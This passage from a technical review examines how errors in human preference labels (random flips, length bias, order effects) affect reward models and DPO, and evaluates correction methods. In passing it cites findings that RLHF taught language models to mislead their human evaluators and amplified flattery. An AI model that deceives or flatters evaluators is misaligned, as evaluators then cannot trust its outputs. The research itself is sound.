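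Wu argues that close pairs have a disproportionate effect on what a reward model learns. The logistic loss does produce a larger gradient for a pair with a small margin than for one the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, but labels on close pairs often conflict, so their gradients mostly cancel. A network might behave differently from the linear model if it can tell close pairs from clear ones and learn a separate rule for each. Wu doesn't explain how the margins were measured, which makes the result hard to check. The result is good evidence that it matters which labels are flipped, but weak evidence that errors on close pairs do the most harm.

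### From the reward model to the policy

Smaller margins don't affect best-of-N selection, where developers generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score, because only the order of the scores matters. In reinforcement learning, if all margins shrink by the same factor, developers can compensate by lowering β, but this doesn't fix pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

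Wu tested best-of-N selection by having reward models trained at different flip rates choose among up to 64 Gemma-3n-E4B responses to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained without added flips scored the chosen responses. When that model also made the choices, the score was 0.335 higher than for a random response. The improvement shrank as the flip rate rose and was close to zero at 50%. Rescaling a model's scores can't change which response it ranks highest, so the loss must come from changes in the ranking.

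The comparison probably exaggerates the harm at low flip rates. The reward model trained without added flips graded its own selections, so any response it wrongly preferred also received a high grade, an advantage the other reward models lacked. Measuring how much quality the selected responses lost at 10% or 20% flips would require an independent judge. The result at 50% is more reliable, but it is also expected, since labels flipped half the time carry no information.

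The score each reward model gave its chosen response rose as the number of candidates grew, even with 50% of the labels flipped. This would happen with any scores, because adding candidates can never lower the maximum. A developer who watched only these scores would therefore see improvement whether or not the responses were getting better.

Experiments with DPO, which has no separate reward model, show that policies can get worse at flip rates where reward-model accuracy looks stable. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO is highly sensitive to random flips of up to 30% on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the dataset on which the reward models of Shen and colleagues kept 85% to 94% of their best accuracy. Label smoothing and rDPO slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the experiments described earlier, with about 20,000 comparisons each, Luo and colleagues found a large loss for DPO at 30% flips.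 Nishimori and colleagues found a smaller loss at 40%, but they measured it against fixed reference responses instead of those of a model trained on the original labels.

Gao and colleagues found a gentler decline below 30%, probably partly because their dataset was larger. At a 30% flip rate, their 370,000 pairs of summaries had an effective size of about 60,000, while 20,000 pairs would have only 3,200. Wu didn't train policies by reinforcement learning on the corrupted reward models, so the best-of-N results can't show how flips in HH-RLHF would affect a policy that keeps optimising against the learned scores.

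## Are the errors in human comparisons random flips?

Unlike most of the flips that researchers add in experiments, annotators' own errors may not be random. The random-flip model assumes that every pair has a correct order and that the flip rate is the same for every pair and below one half. It also assumes that errors are independent of one another and that the order in which annotators see the responses doesn't systematically bias their labels. Some of these assumptions can hold while others fail, and agreement rates, the most common evidence about annotators, can't show on their own which ones fail.

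### How often people agree

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two rates of agreement on pairwise comparisons, 72.6% among the labellers who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two projects that collected human judgements of chatbot responses. When Wu had 50 people recruited online compare pairs from HH-RLHF, they agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

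People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same response in 68% of the pairs. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the responses in the opposite order, and more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same.

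| Who was compared with whom | Agreement | Highest flip rate this allows |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labellers with each other | 72.6% | 16% |
| AlpacaFarm annotators with each other | 66% | 22% |
| MT-Bench annotators with each other | 63% | 25% |
| Anthropic researchers with crowd workers | 63% | 25% |
| 50 online participants with HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% | 33% |
| Ten people with themselves, three days later | 68% | 20% |
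| Multilingual verdicts with repeats in the opposite order | over 90% | 5% |

The flip rates in the last column come from the earlier formula, which attributes all disagreement to independent flips. They would be lower if some of the disagreement came from close pairs. The formula also assumes that both sides err equally often. If Anthropic's researchers made no errors, the crowd workers' flip rate could be as high as 37%.

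Other studies show that raters still disagree in newer datasets. These studies report kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of responses from a system for dementia caregivers and reached a kappa of 0.52. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, both general datasets, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

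### Does every pair have a correct order?

MultiPref has four annotators for each of its 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of its 12,000. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs for which nobody had more than a slight preference.

These percentages don't contradict the random-flip model. With four annotators and a flip rate of 12%, at least one would dissent on 40% of pairs even if one response were always clearly better. The reasons for the disagreements are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and recorded likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. They listed length as a likely cause of 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and an ambiguous prompt for about a fifth of both. For example,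 when a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described the server and the other imitated its command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request. They listed mistakes or nonsense in the responses for only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The sample contained only contested pairs, so the analysis can't show how often the same differences appear in pairs on which everyone agrees. Some of those pairs also differ in length. Still, in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had an annotator who significantly preferred it. Accidental clicks seem unlikely to explain most of these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which judgements of offensive language varied with people's backgrounds, so a different pool of annotators might produce a different majority.

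On the other hand, if stable differences in taste caused most disagreement, people should agree with themselves much more often than with others. The 68% self-agreement rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is within the table's range for agreement between different people, 56.1% to 72.6%. The tasks differ, and with 75 pairs the true rate could be about 57% to 79%, so this is only a hint that much of the variation occurs within each person.

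Defining the correct order as the one most people prefer, and counting minority views as random flips, doesn't always work because majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match these majorities. Random flips can't produce this cycle from a single correct order, because they leave the majority in every pair unchanged.

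*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulates mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and finds that about 6% of them produce a cycle. The simulation treats every mixture as equally likely, but real opinions are not distributed that way. Cycles also require a divided population. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three majority shares add up to at most 200%, and at least one of them is 67% or less.

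There is little direct evidence of cycles in human judgements. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed several hundred cycles from UltraFeedback by switching criteria between pairs of responses, for example comparing one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. An annotator who switched criteria in this way would produce cycles, but the researchers chose the criteria here, so these cycles are not evidence that annotators do this.

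Feng and colleagues tested people for inconsistency on all 15 pairs among six responses, in both presentation orders, which gives 30 judgements per question. On difficult questions, about 6.5 of the 30 would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. People's verdicts depended on presentation order in five of the 15 pairs (33%), and each of those pairs needs at least one change. That leaves only about 1.5 changes for conflicts between different pairs, and careless slips would account for some of those.

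The assumption that responses have a single correct order therefore fails for questions of style and for ambiguous prompts, but it is more plausible when one response is more accurate.

### Can the flip rate exceed one half?

When the flip rate is above one half, more labels reinforce the wrong answer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be such a case. People compared short clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, and their choices contradicted the benchmark's reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. If that reward defines the correct answer, the average flip rate is above one half in both datasets, so it must exceed one half on at least some pairs.

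Yang and colleagues call these labels exceptionally noisy, but the annotators may have been using a different criterion from the benchmark's reward. The reward formula adds up a score at every moment of a clip, while a person sees a hand and a pen and judges which attempt looks better. An annotator who prefers smoother attempts can consistently disagree with the formula without making a mistake.

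The trained policies' scores do not clearly support this explanation. Policies trained with the method of Yang and colleagues scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two tasks, and those trained with an earlier method, DPPO, scored 76.3 and 75.1. Such scores would be surprising if most labels were wrong. But on the pen tasks, the training settings of Yang and colleagues include a term for imitating recorded behaviour, which could produce good scores even with useless labels. A third method scored only 4.5 and 14.4 on the same tasks.

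Having more than one annotator label each pair would show whether the errors are random flips. If every label independently had a 0.6 probability of differing from the benchmark, two annotators would agree on only 52% of pairs. If they agreed much more often while still differing from the benchmark at that rate, they would be applying a shared standard of their own. A reward model trained on their labels would then learn that standard, which is a failure only if the developer wanted it to learn the benchmark's standard.

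Wang and colleagues report an even worse-looking figure for language data. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and ranked validation pairs by how strongly the models' average score favoured the recorded winner. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on only 16.4% of the 500 lowest-ranked pairs.

This doesn't show that the annotators were likely to get those pairs wrong. A pair ranks at the bottom because its label contradicts the reward models' scores, so sorting puts mislabelled pairs there even if every pair is equally likely to be flipped. With a uniform flip rate of 20%, perfect reward models and no close pairs, the bottom fifth of the list would consist entirely of flips.

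Error rates probably exceed one half on some pairs. Feng and colleagues cite research in which people favoured answers that matched their false beliefs, and Wu cites work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught language models to mislead their human evaluators. If most annotators believe a false claim, a majority vote will favour the response that repeats it. The assumption therefore fails on some pairs when the goal is accuracy, but none of these studies measures how many.

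### Is the flip rate the same for every pair?

People are less consistent about close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". The difference could be due to chance, since with so few pairs its standard error is about 11 percentage points. Feng and colleagues timed 20 graduate-level researchers, who took 7.3 minutes per comparison when the responses came from six models of different ability and 10.4 minutes when all the responses came from one model. In Wang and colleagues' sorted list, GPT-4's choices matched 54.4% of the labels for pairs that the reward models scored almost equally, and 95.6% for pairs where they scored the recorded winner higher by the widest margin.

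None of this rules out a uniform flip rate, because randomness in people's choices would by itself make them disagree more about close pairs. Low agreement on a close pair may not mean that annotators are guessing, since *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness scores.

Clear pairs are more informative, because nearly all disagreement about them should come from flips. If participants called a response "much better" only when the gap was large, their 73.9% consistency would imply a flip rate of about 15%. The repeated comparisons in *PARIKSHA* imply a rate of at most about 5%, even with close pairs included. These results suggest that flip rates differ at least between tasks, although participants may not always have used "much better" to mean a large gap.

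A bias towards a feature of the responses also makes the flip rate uneven. Zhang and colleagues note that annotators as a group tend to favour long responses, although individuals differ. Suppose a developer wants to reward quality regardless of length, but annotators choose as if being longer added 0.5 to a response's reward. If the quality gap is 1, the better response wins 82% of the time when it is longer and 62% when it is shorter, compared with 73% without the bias. If length adds 1.5 instead, a shorter response that is better by 1 wins only 38% of the time. A bias can therefore reverse the majority on close pairs even if it is too weak to do so on clear ones.

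Flattery and a confident tone could work in the same way. Wu cites a 2026 paper by Itai Shapira and colleagues in which RLHF amplifies flattery if labellers are biased towards it. That supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how often labellers choose a worse response because it flatters them.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also argue that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more errors. To show how common errors are, they ran Cleanlab, an automatic error detector, on several datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the examples in HelpSteer, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP.

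The last two figures are implausible as flip rates. The detector processed 321,600 examples from HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so it apparently treated each response as a separate example. A good response that lost to a better one can then look mislabelled. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were random flips, the 10,000 SHP comparisons in the experiment by Pukdee and colleagues would have been about as informative as 20 clean ones. Yet the reward model trained on them ordered 78.4% of the test pairs correctly.

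The assumption that all comparisons have the same error rate fails wherever annotators favour length or style and the developer doesn't, even without a reliable estimate of each rate.

### Do annotators' errors cancel out?

Errors cancel out over many comparisons if they are independent. Errors by the same annotator often aren't, because the annotator brings the same habits to every pair. Suppose 50 annotators label 2,000 pairs each, and any two errors by the same annotator have a correlation of only 0.01. The standard formula from survey statistics multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + 1,999 × 0.01, or about 21. The 100,000 labels then measure an average tendency, such as how much annotators favour length, about as precisely as 4,800 independent labels would. Hiring more annotators reduces this problem, but collecting more labels from the same ones barely helps.

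Hiring more annotators doesn't remove errors that they all share. If the guidelines praise thorough answers, for example, annotators may all favour padded ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human comparisons of responses that contained advertisements, repeatedly split the data into random halves, and estimated the preferences separately in each. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't. Individual slips had therefore largely averaged out, but a bias common to all annotators would appear in both halves and leave the reliability just as high.

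Software can also introduce a shared error. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that was found only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The annotator was a language model, but a bug could also corrupt human labels after annotators enter them and before they are stored.

Wu's experiment with 50 participants tested whether annotators would notice such a fault. Each person chose the better response in 20 pairs. After half of the pairs, the next page showed one response, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked for a justification. On four of these pages per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people never reported one. Some wrote confident reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

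Wu concludes that people construct preferences while answering, so their errors are systematic and random-noise corrections won't remove them, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The swap came after the choice, when participants could no longer see the two responses side by side, so the 91% figure measures what people notice afterwards and can't be converted into a flip rate. The responses were also short, at 50 to 500 characters, and about 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in many cases only in a questionnaire at the end. The result does show that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to detect reversed labels.

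Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give evidence that inconsistent annotators' ratings lean in one direction. They used two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

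Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this can't be symmetric noise. But random answers can also lower the average, because the scale has limits. If a prompt deserves a score of 80 and 30% of its ratings are random numbers between 0 and 100, the average falls to 71. Careless annotators will therefore look lenient whenever most prompts deserve a score above 50. Removing annotators at random would also change some of the 18.6%, since some majorities are close.

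The data consist of ratings of single items, and the PluriHarms result on wording comes from three pairs of prompts. In a pairwise comparison, being equally lenient towards both responses would not change which one an annotator chooses. The study is good evidence that some annotators are much less consistent than others, but weak evidence that errors in comparisons are biased in one direction. Differences between annotators are less harmful if the developer assigns pairs to them at random, because each pair then has the same chance of getting a careless annotator.

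Independence thus holds roughly for individual slips. It fails for personal habits, shared guidelines and software faults.

### Does presentation order matter?

People can favour an option because of its position without knowing it. Wu recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

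The effect seems smaller in preference data. Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. If this came entirely from a habit of picking the second response, they would be choosing it regardless of its content on about 5% of pairs, which would act like a flip rate of about 2.5% if presentation order were random. But the paper suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the annotators may have had no such habit. *PARIKSHA* found no particular preference for either position.

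The 33% instability that Feng and colleagues found on difficult questions combines position bias with ordinary changes of mind, so the effect of position alone may be smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 32% of choices changed after three days in an experiment that didn't study presentation order. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to repeat some pairs in the same order and others in the opposite order.

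Developers can make a position habit harmless by randomising the order of each pair before the annotator sees it, as shown earlier. Wu and *LLMAdBench* both did this. The habit may be strongest on close pairs, as the identical stockings suggest, but with random order it only moves the labels for those pairs nearer to an even split.

| Assumption | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair has one correct order | Opposite preferences in 24% to 39% of pairs, often over length or an ambiguous prompt | Fails for style and ambiguous prompts; plausible for accuracy |
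| The flip rate is below one half on every pair | 55% and 60% of labels contradict the benchmark on two robot-hand tasks; shared false beliefs | Fails on some pairs, depending on the standard; nobody knows how many |
| The flip rate is the same for all pairs | A group preference for longer responses; different consistency in different tasks | Fails |
| Errors are independent | Stable averages, but also personal habits and a dataset-wide scoring bug | Holds roughly for individual slips; fails for shared causes |
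| Presentation order is random and harmless | A lean of 5.1 points in one dataset and none in another | Holds by design if a coin toss sets the order |

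## What survives when the flips depend on the pair?

Suppose annotators toss a coin for 20% of labels and judge properly the rest of the time. A response that would win with probability p under proper judgment then wins with probability 0.8p + 0.1, which is above one half exactly when p is. Now suppose they instead pick the longer response for that 20%. A better response that is also shorter then wins with probability 0.8p, so it loses its majority whenever p is below 0.625, which corresponds to a reward gap below 0.51.

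| Reward gap | p | Better response's wins with coin tosses | With length-picking, if it is shorter | With length-picking, if it is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.50 (just under) | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Collecting more labels makes this error more likely. At a reward gap of 0.2, the worse but longer response wins the majority of 100 labels about 87% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 labels almost always. In general, if annotators pick the longer response regardless of quality on a share q of labels, a shorter response needs a reward lead of more than −log(1 − 2q) to keep its majority. That lead is 0.22 at q = 0.1 and 1.61 at q = 0.4. If q is 0.5 or more, no lead is large enough.

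If length is unrelated to quality, both habits reverse 10% of all labels, and neither has a flip rate above one half on any pair. But coin tosses reverse labels in both directions, while length-picking only reverses labels that would have gone to the shorter response.

### When both labels of a pair have the same flip rate

Flips do much less damage if their rate varies from pair to pair but doesn't depend on which response the annotator would otherwise have chosen. Write ε(A, B) for the flip rate of a pair. Then

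p̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε(A, B))(p − 1/2),

so every majority stays correct as long as ε(A, B) is below one half for every pair. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that under this condition the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the clean labels. The earlier proof for symmetric losses carries over pair by pair, except that each pair now has its own weight, 1 − 2ε(A, B). As in the earlier example of the interface that always shows the longer response first, the weights matter only if the classifier can't choose its answer for each pair separately.

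The bound for imperfect classifiers depends on the highest flip rate, ε_max. If a classifier's error rate on noisy labels is 1 percentage point above the lowest possible, its error rate on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) points above the lowest possible. This limit is 1.7 points when ε_max is 0.2, 5 points when it is 0.4, and 50 points when it is 0.49.

Only the threshold of one half stays the same when flip rates vary between pairs. Suppose a developer wants to keep only pairs in which one response would win more than 80% of clean labels. The correct cutoff for noisy labels is 77% if the pair's flip rate is 5%, but 62% if it is 30%, so the developer would have to know each pair's rate.

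A reward model also can't choose its answer for each pair separately, because it gives each response a single score. With the logistic loss, this can lead the model to misrank two responses even when most labels for every pair are correct. Suppose that A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 2.8 and 0, that annotators compare all three pairs equally often, and that flips reverse 40% of the labels for A against C but none of the others. A still wins both of its comparisons, by 55% to 45% against B and by 59% to 41% against C. But B beats C 94% of the time, so B has more total wins (1.39 against 1.14 when each pair meets once). When all pairs are equally common, the logistic loss ranks responses by their total wins, so it puts B above A. This couldn't happen with a uniform flip rate. The sigmoid loss would still rank A first if training reached its minimum, because a single set of scores can match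 all three majorities.

### When flips become rarer as the gap widens

It seems plausible that annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. Menon and colleagues show that, under three conditions, noise of this kind preserves the order of the inputs' probabilities as well as the majorities, so an input with a higher clean probability also has a higher noisy one. First, the flip rates depend only on a score that ranks the inputs in the same order as their clean probabilities. Second, the rates are highest where the clean probability is near one half and fall on both sides. Third, the flip rate for positive labels minus the rate for negative labels never increases as the score rises.

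For pairs, the natural quantity to use is the reward gap Δ. If the flip rate is the same for both labels and only falls as the absolute gap grows, all three conditions hold, and pairs with larger gaps have more uneven splits of labels. For example, let the flip rate be 1/(1 + exp(|Δ|)). At a gap of 1, 27% of labels flip, and the better response wins 61% of labels instead of the 73% it would win without flips. At a gap of 3, 5% flip, and it wins 91% instead of 95%.

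Flips that depend only on the gap are equivalent to a different link function, so the earlier results for the logistic loss still hold. It ranks responses correctly if every response is compared with the same opponents, or if the reward is linear and the feature differences have an elliptical distribution. The chain of comparisons is still a problem, but these flips proportionally shrink small gaps the most, whereas uniform flips shrink large ones the most. If A is 2 above X, and B is 2.2 above X in two steps of 1.1, the fitted gaps place A 1.33 above X and B only 1.02, which wrongly ranks A above B.

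A developer with a linear reward can learn its weights without knowing the flip rates by using the Isotron, which alternates between adjusting the weights and fitting an increasing curve of any shape that maps score to probability. Menon and colleagues tested it on images of the digits 6 and 7, with labels flipped more often near the boundary between the two digits. With 45% of the training labels flipped, the Isotron classified 81% of new images correctly, compared with 69% for ridge regression, a form of least-squares regression that penalises large weights. With 16% or fewer flipped, the two methods' accuracies differed by no more than about a third of a percentage point.

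These results don't apply to annotators who favour length, because their flip rate depends on which response is longer and not only on the reward gap.

### Why noisy labels can't reveal a length bias

Suppose annotators compare many long responses with short ones of a certain kind, and the labels split evenly. The short responses might win 62.5% of the time on quality, with annotators picking the longer one regardless of quality on 20% of labels. The split would also be even if the long responses won 62.5% of the time on quality and annotators picked the shorter one regardless on 20% of labels. Collecting more of these labels can't show which explanation is right.

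Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, build a proof on this idea. They allow the flip rates to vary with both the input and its correct label, and write ρ for the largest permitted sum of an input's two rates. Whatever method a developer uses and however many noisy labels there are, in the worst case the expected error rate stays at least ρ/16 above the lowest possible. The example above is their construction with ρ = 0.4, for which the bound is 2.5 percentage points. It holds even if the correct label is certain for some inputs, which is enough to estimate the rates under class-conditional noise. (The flips are still random here once the rates are fixed, unlike adversarial errors, where someone chooses the individual labels to reverse.)

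The paper also shows that ordinary training on the noisy labels has an excess error of at most 3ρ, plus a term that shrinks with more data. It concludes that ordinary training is optimal because this upper bound and the lower bound are both proportional to ρ. But the upper bound is 48 times the lower one, and at ρ = 0.4 it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

### Why ignoring the noise can be near-optimal

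Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise* (subtitled "Ignorance Is Bliss"), give tighter bounds by measuring how much of the signal survives for each input. With two labels, their relative signal strength is

(p̃ − 1/2) / (p − 1/2),

or zero if this is negative. Uniform flips give a strength of 1 − 2ε for every pair. With the 20% length habit, a shorter response that is better by 3 has a strength of 0.58, one that is better by 1 has 0.37, and one that is better by less than 0.51 has zero. If the better response is the longer one, the strength is above 1, because the habit exaggerates its lead.

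Suppose that the strength exceeds some level κ for all but a share u of the inputs. For two labels, Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an expected error rate closer to the lowest possible than

u/2 + a term of order 1/(κ√n),

where n is the number of noisy labels. Simply choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels achieves

u + a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n),

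apart from logarithmic factors, where V measures the complexity of the set of candidate classifiers. More data shrinks only the second term. With uniform flips, u is zero and κ is essentially 1 − 2ε, which gives the familiar factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² in the number of labels.

Ignoring the flips does so well because the alternatives have no extra information to use. Where the signal is strong, following the majority is correct. Where flips have reversed the majority, a method that can't identify the affected inputs will get them wrong. A method that could identify them but knew nothing else would have to guess, and would be right half the time. This accounts for the difference between u and u/2. A developer who knows that annotators favour length has extra information, so the lower bound no longer applies.

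The upper bound also assumes that the set of candidates contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, and that training minimises the number of disagreements with those labels. The bound doesn't cover reward models trained with the logistic loss.

Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse of the equal-rates result, so equal flip rates below one half within each input are both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for every possible p. Without choice randomness, the better response would always win before flipping, and it is enough that both rates are below one half. A length habit at 20% can therefore reverse a majority only when there is choice randomness, and it does so on close pairs.

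Large networks tend to memorise the errors when all their layers are trained on noisy labels, so Zhu and colleagues recommend taking features from a network that never saw the labels and training only a simple classifier on top. They tested this on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labelled by people. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong, yet a linear classifier on features from the image model DINOv2 reached 95.7% accuracy. They estimate that a wrong label is the most likely one for at most 4% of the images.

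This evidence about human errors is encouraging, but photographs are a favourable case. A picture of a frog has a correct label, and mistaken annotators can spread their errors over nine wrong ones. A comparison has only one wrong answer, and many pairs are close in quality. Using features learned without labels wouldn't remove a length bias from a reward model, because a linear classifier can learn to reward length from any features that encode it.

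### Learning the flip rate of each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which accounts for label flips in its likelihood, with a separate flip rate for each pair. A logistic regression predicts this rate from the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit DPO rewards, using the average and absolute difference of each. Training alternates between the language model and this regression. A label with a predicted flip rate of 50% has no effect on the language model, and a label with a higher rate trains it towards the response that the annotator rejected.

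FA-DPO assumes that a few features predict the flip rate, instead of assuming that the rate is uniform. But all the features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so the predicted rate can't depend on which one won. The method can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ greatly, but not that annotators lean towards the longer response.

The labels are ambiguous in another way. They fit a correct reward with 20% flips exactly as well as a reversed reward with 80% flips, because the likelihood doesn't change if every flip rate ε becomes 1 − ε and every reward gap changes sign. To settle on the right solution, FA-DPO relies on a warm-up stage in which an early version of the language model guides the regression, which works if the early model is right about most pairs. In one test with 20% flips, accuracy was between 77% and 85% without the warm-up and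 between 97% and 99% with it. The paper's theorems don't cover this ambiguity. One shows that the correct preferences can be recovered if the flip rates are known, and another shows that the flip rates can be recovered if the preferences are known.

To test the method, the researchers simulated a flip rate for each pair from such features and reversed every label whose rate reached 0.8. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, and measured how often its implicit reward matched unflipped test labels.

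| Labels reversed | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | HH_Golden, DPO | HH_Golden, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 67.2% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 71.0% | 73.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

As in Wu's experiment with targeted reversals, the pair determines whether its label is flipped, so the flip rate is 100% on the chosen pairs and zero on the rest. This explains both patterns in the table. On HH_Golden, where the two responses differ greatly in quality, DPO's accuracy stays close to the share of labels that were not flipped, as we would expect if it learned the reversed preferences along with the correct ones. FA-DPO loses almost nothing, because a label reversed by a predictable rule is as informative as a correct one to a model that has learned the rule.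 Human errors are surely less predictable, so these results are a best case for the method.

The rows without added flips are more realistic, since any errors in their labels were already in the original data. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was 4.8 points more accurate than DPO. But its responses were no better: they beat the starting model's responses 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

### Using a few clean labels

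Im and Grigas conclude that learning under such noise requires either stronger assumptions or some clean labels. Pan and colleagues use some clean labels in CleanRM, which estimates two flip rates for each response, one for good labels and one for bad, and uses them to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. If both rates are 20%, the estimates are 1.33 and −0.33, the same as the targets of the unbiased loss.

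CleanRM uses clean labels to check its estimated flip rates. It compares the noisy examples, with their converted labels, to the clean examples, with their true labels. It measures the difference by optimal transport, which matches examples across the two sets so that the total difference in content and labels is as small as possible. Training adjusts the flip rates to reduce this total, then uses them in the unbiased loss. The method needs the two rates for each response to add up to less than 1, and enough clean examples that resemble the noisy ones.

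With 5% of the training data kept clean, CleanRM explained more of the variance in the true labels than any of the 21 other methods tested. (A negative value is worse than always predicting the average.)

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −19% | 38% | 65% |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all responses | 10% | 42% | 69% |
| TrainRef, the best competing method | 29% | 47% | 77% |
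| CleanRM | 34% | 48% | 80% |

Letting the rates vary accounts for most of the improvement on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and for a little under half of it on HelpSteer (second row versus last). Policies trained with CleanRM's rewards were also safer. On HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.67 with ordinary reward training and 0.79 with CleanRM. However, Pan and colleagues simulated the flips, using another reward model's predictions to set the rates. A method that estimates rates from a language model's features is well suited to recovering such noise.

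CleanRM also works with labels for single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave comparisons to future work. The approach is promising for comparisons because it allows the two labels to have different flip rates, which is necessary when annotators tend to favor longer responses.

A developer who already suspects a length bias may need only a few hundred clean labels to correct it. Suppose that the longer response wins 60% of a large set of ordinary labels, but only 50% of 400 clean labels for similar pairs. If annotators pick the longer response because of its length on a share q of the ordinary labels, then q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.6, so q is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.04. The developer can then train with q + (1 − q)σ(Δ) as the probability that the longer response wins, where Δ is its reward lead. This removes the bias if the estimates are accurate. The clean labels need to come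 from people who don't pick responses for their length, and the method doesn't help with a bias that nobody has thought to look for.

### When disagreement reflects different tastes

A developer may instead see a preference for long responses as a legitimate taste, and want the reward model to reflect the average of everyone's utilities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias study this goal in *The Sign Estimator* (2025). They assume that each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, and that a different random annotator labels each pair.

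Ordinary training doesn't recover the simple average of the annotators' preferences. If utilities are linear and the feature differences are normally distributed, minimizing the logistic loss gives a weighted average in which people with strong preferences get less weight. A person's influence rises with the strength of their preferences and then levels off. Someone whose utilities are ten times as large as another person's has about twice the influence, instead of ten times. This follows from the assumptions of Aouad and colleagues, although they state that the most decisive people have no influence in the limit.

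To fix this, they replace the logistic loss with the zero-one loss, which counts how many labels the reward model contradicts. This relies on a symmetry assumption, that for every way in which some people's utilities differ from the average, equally many people differ in the opposite way. The response with the higher average utility then wins most labels in every pair, so minimising the zero-one loss recovers the order of average utilities. The paper states the assumption for each response separately, but the proof needs it to hold for the difference in utility between two responses.

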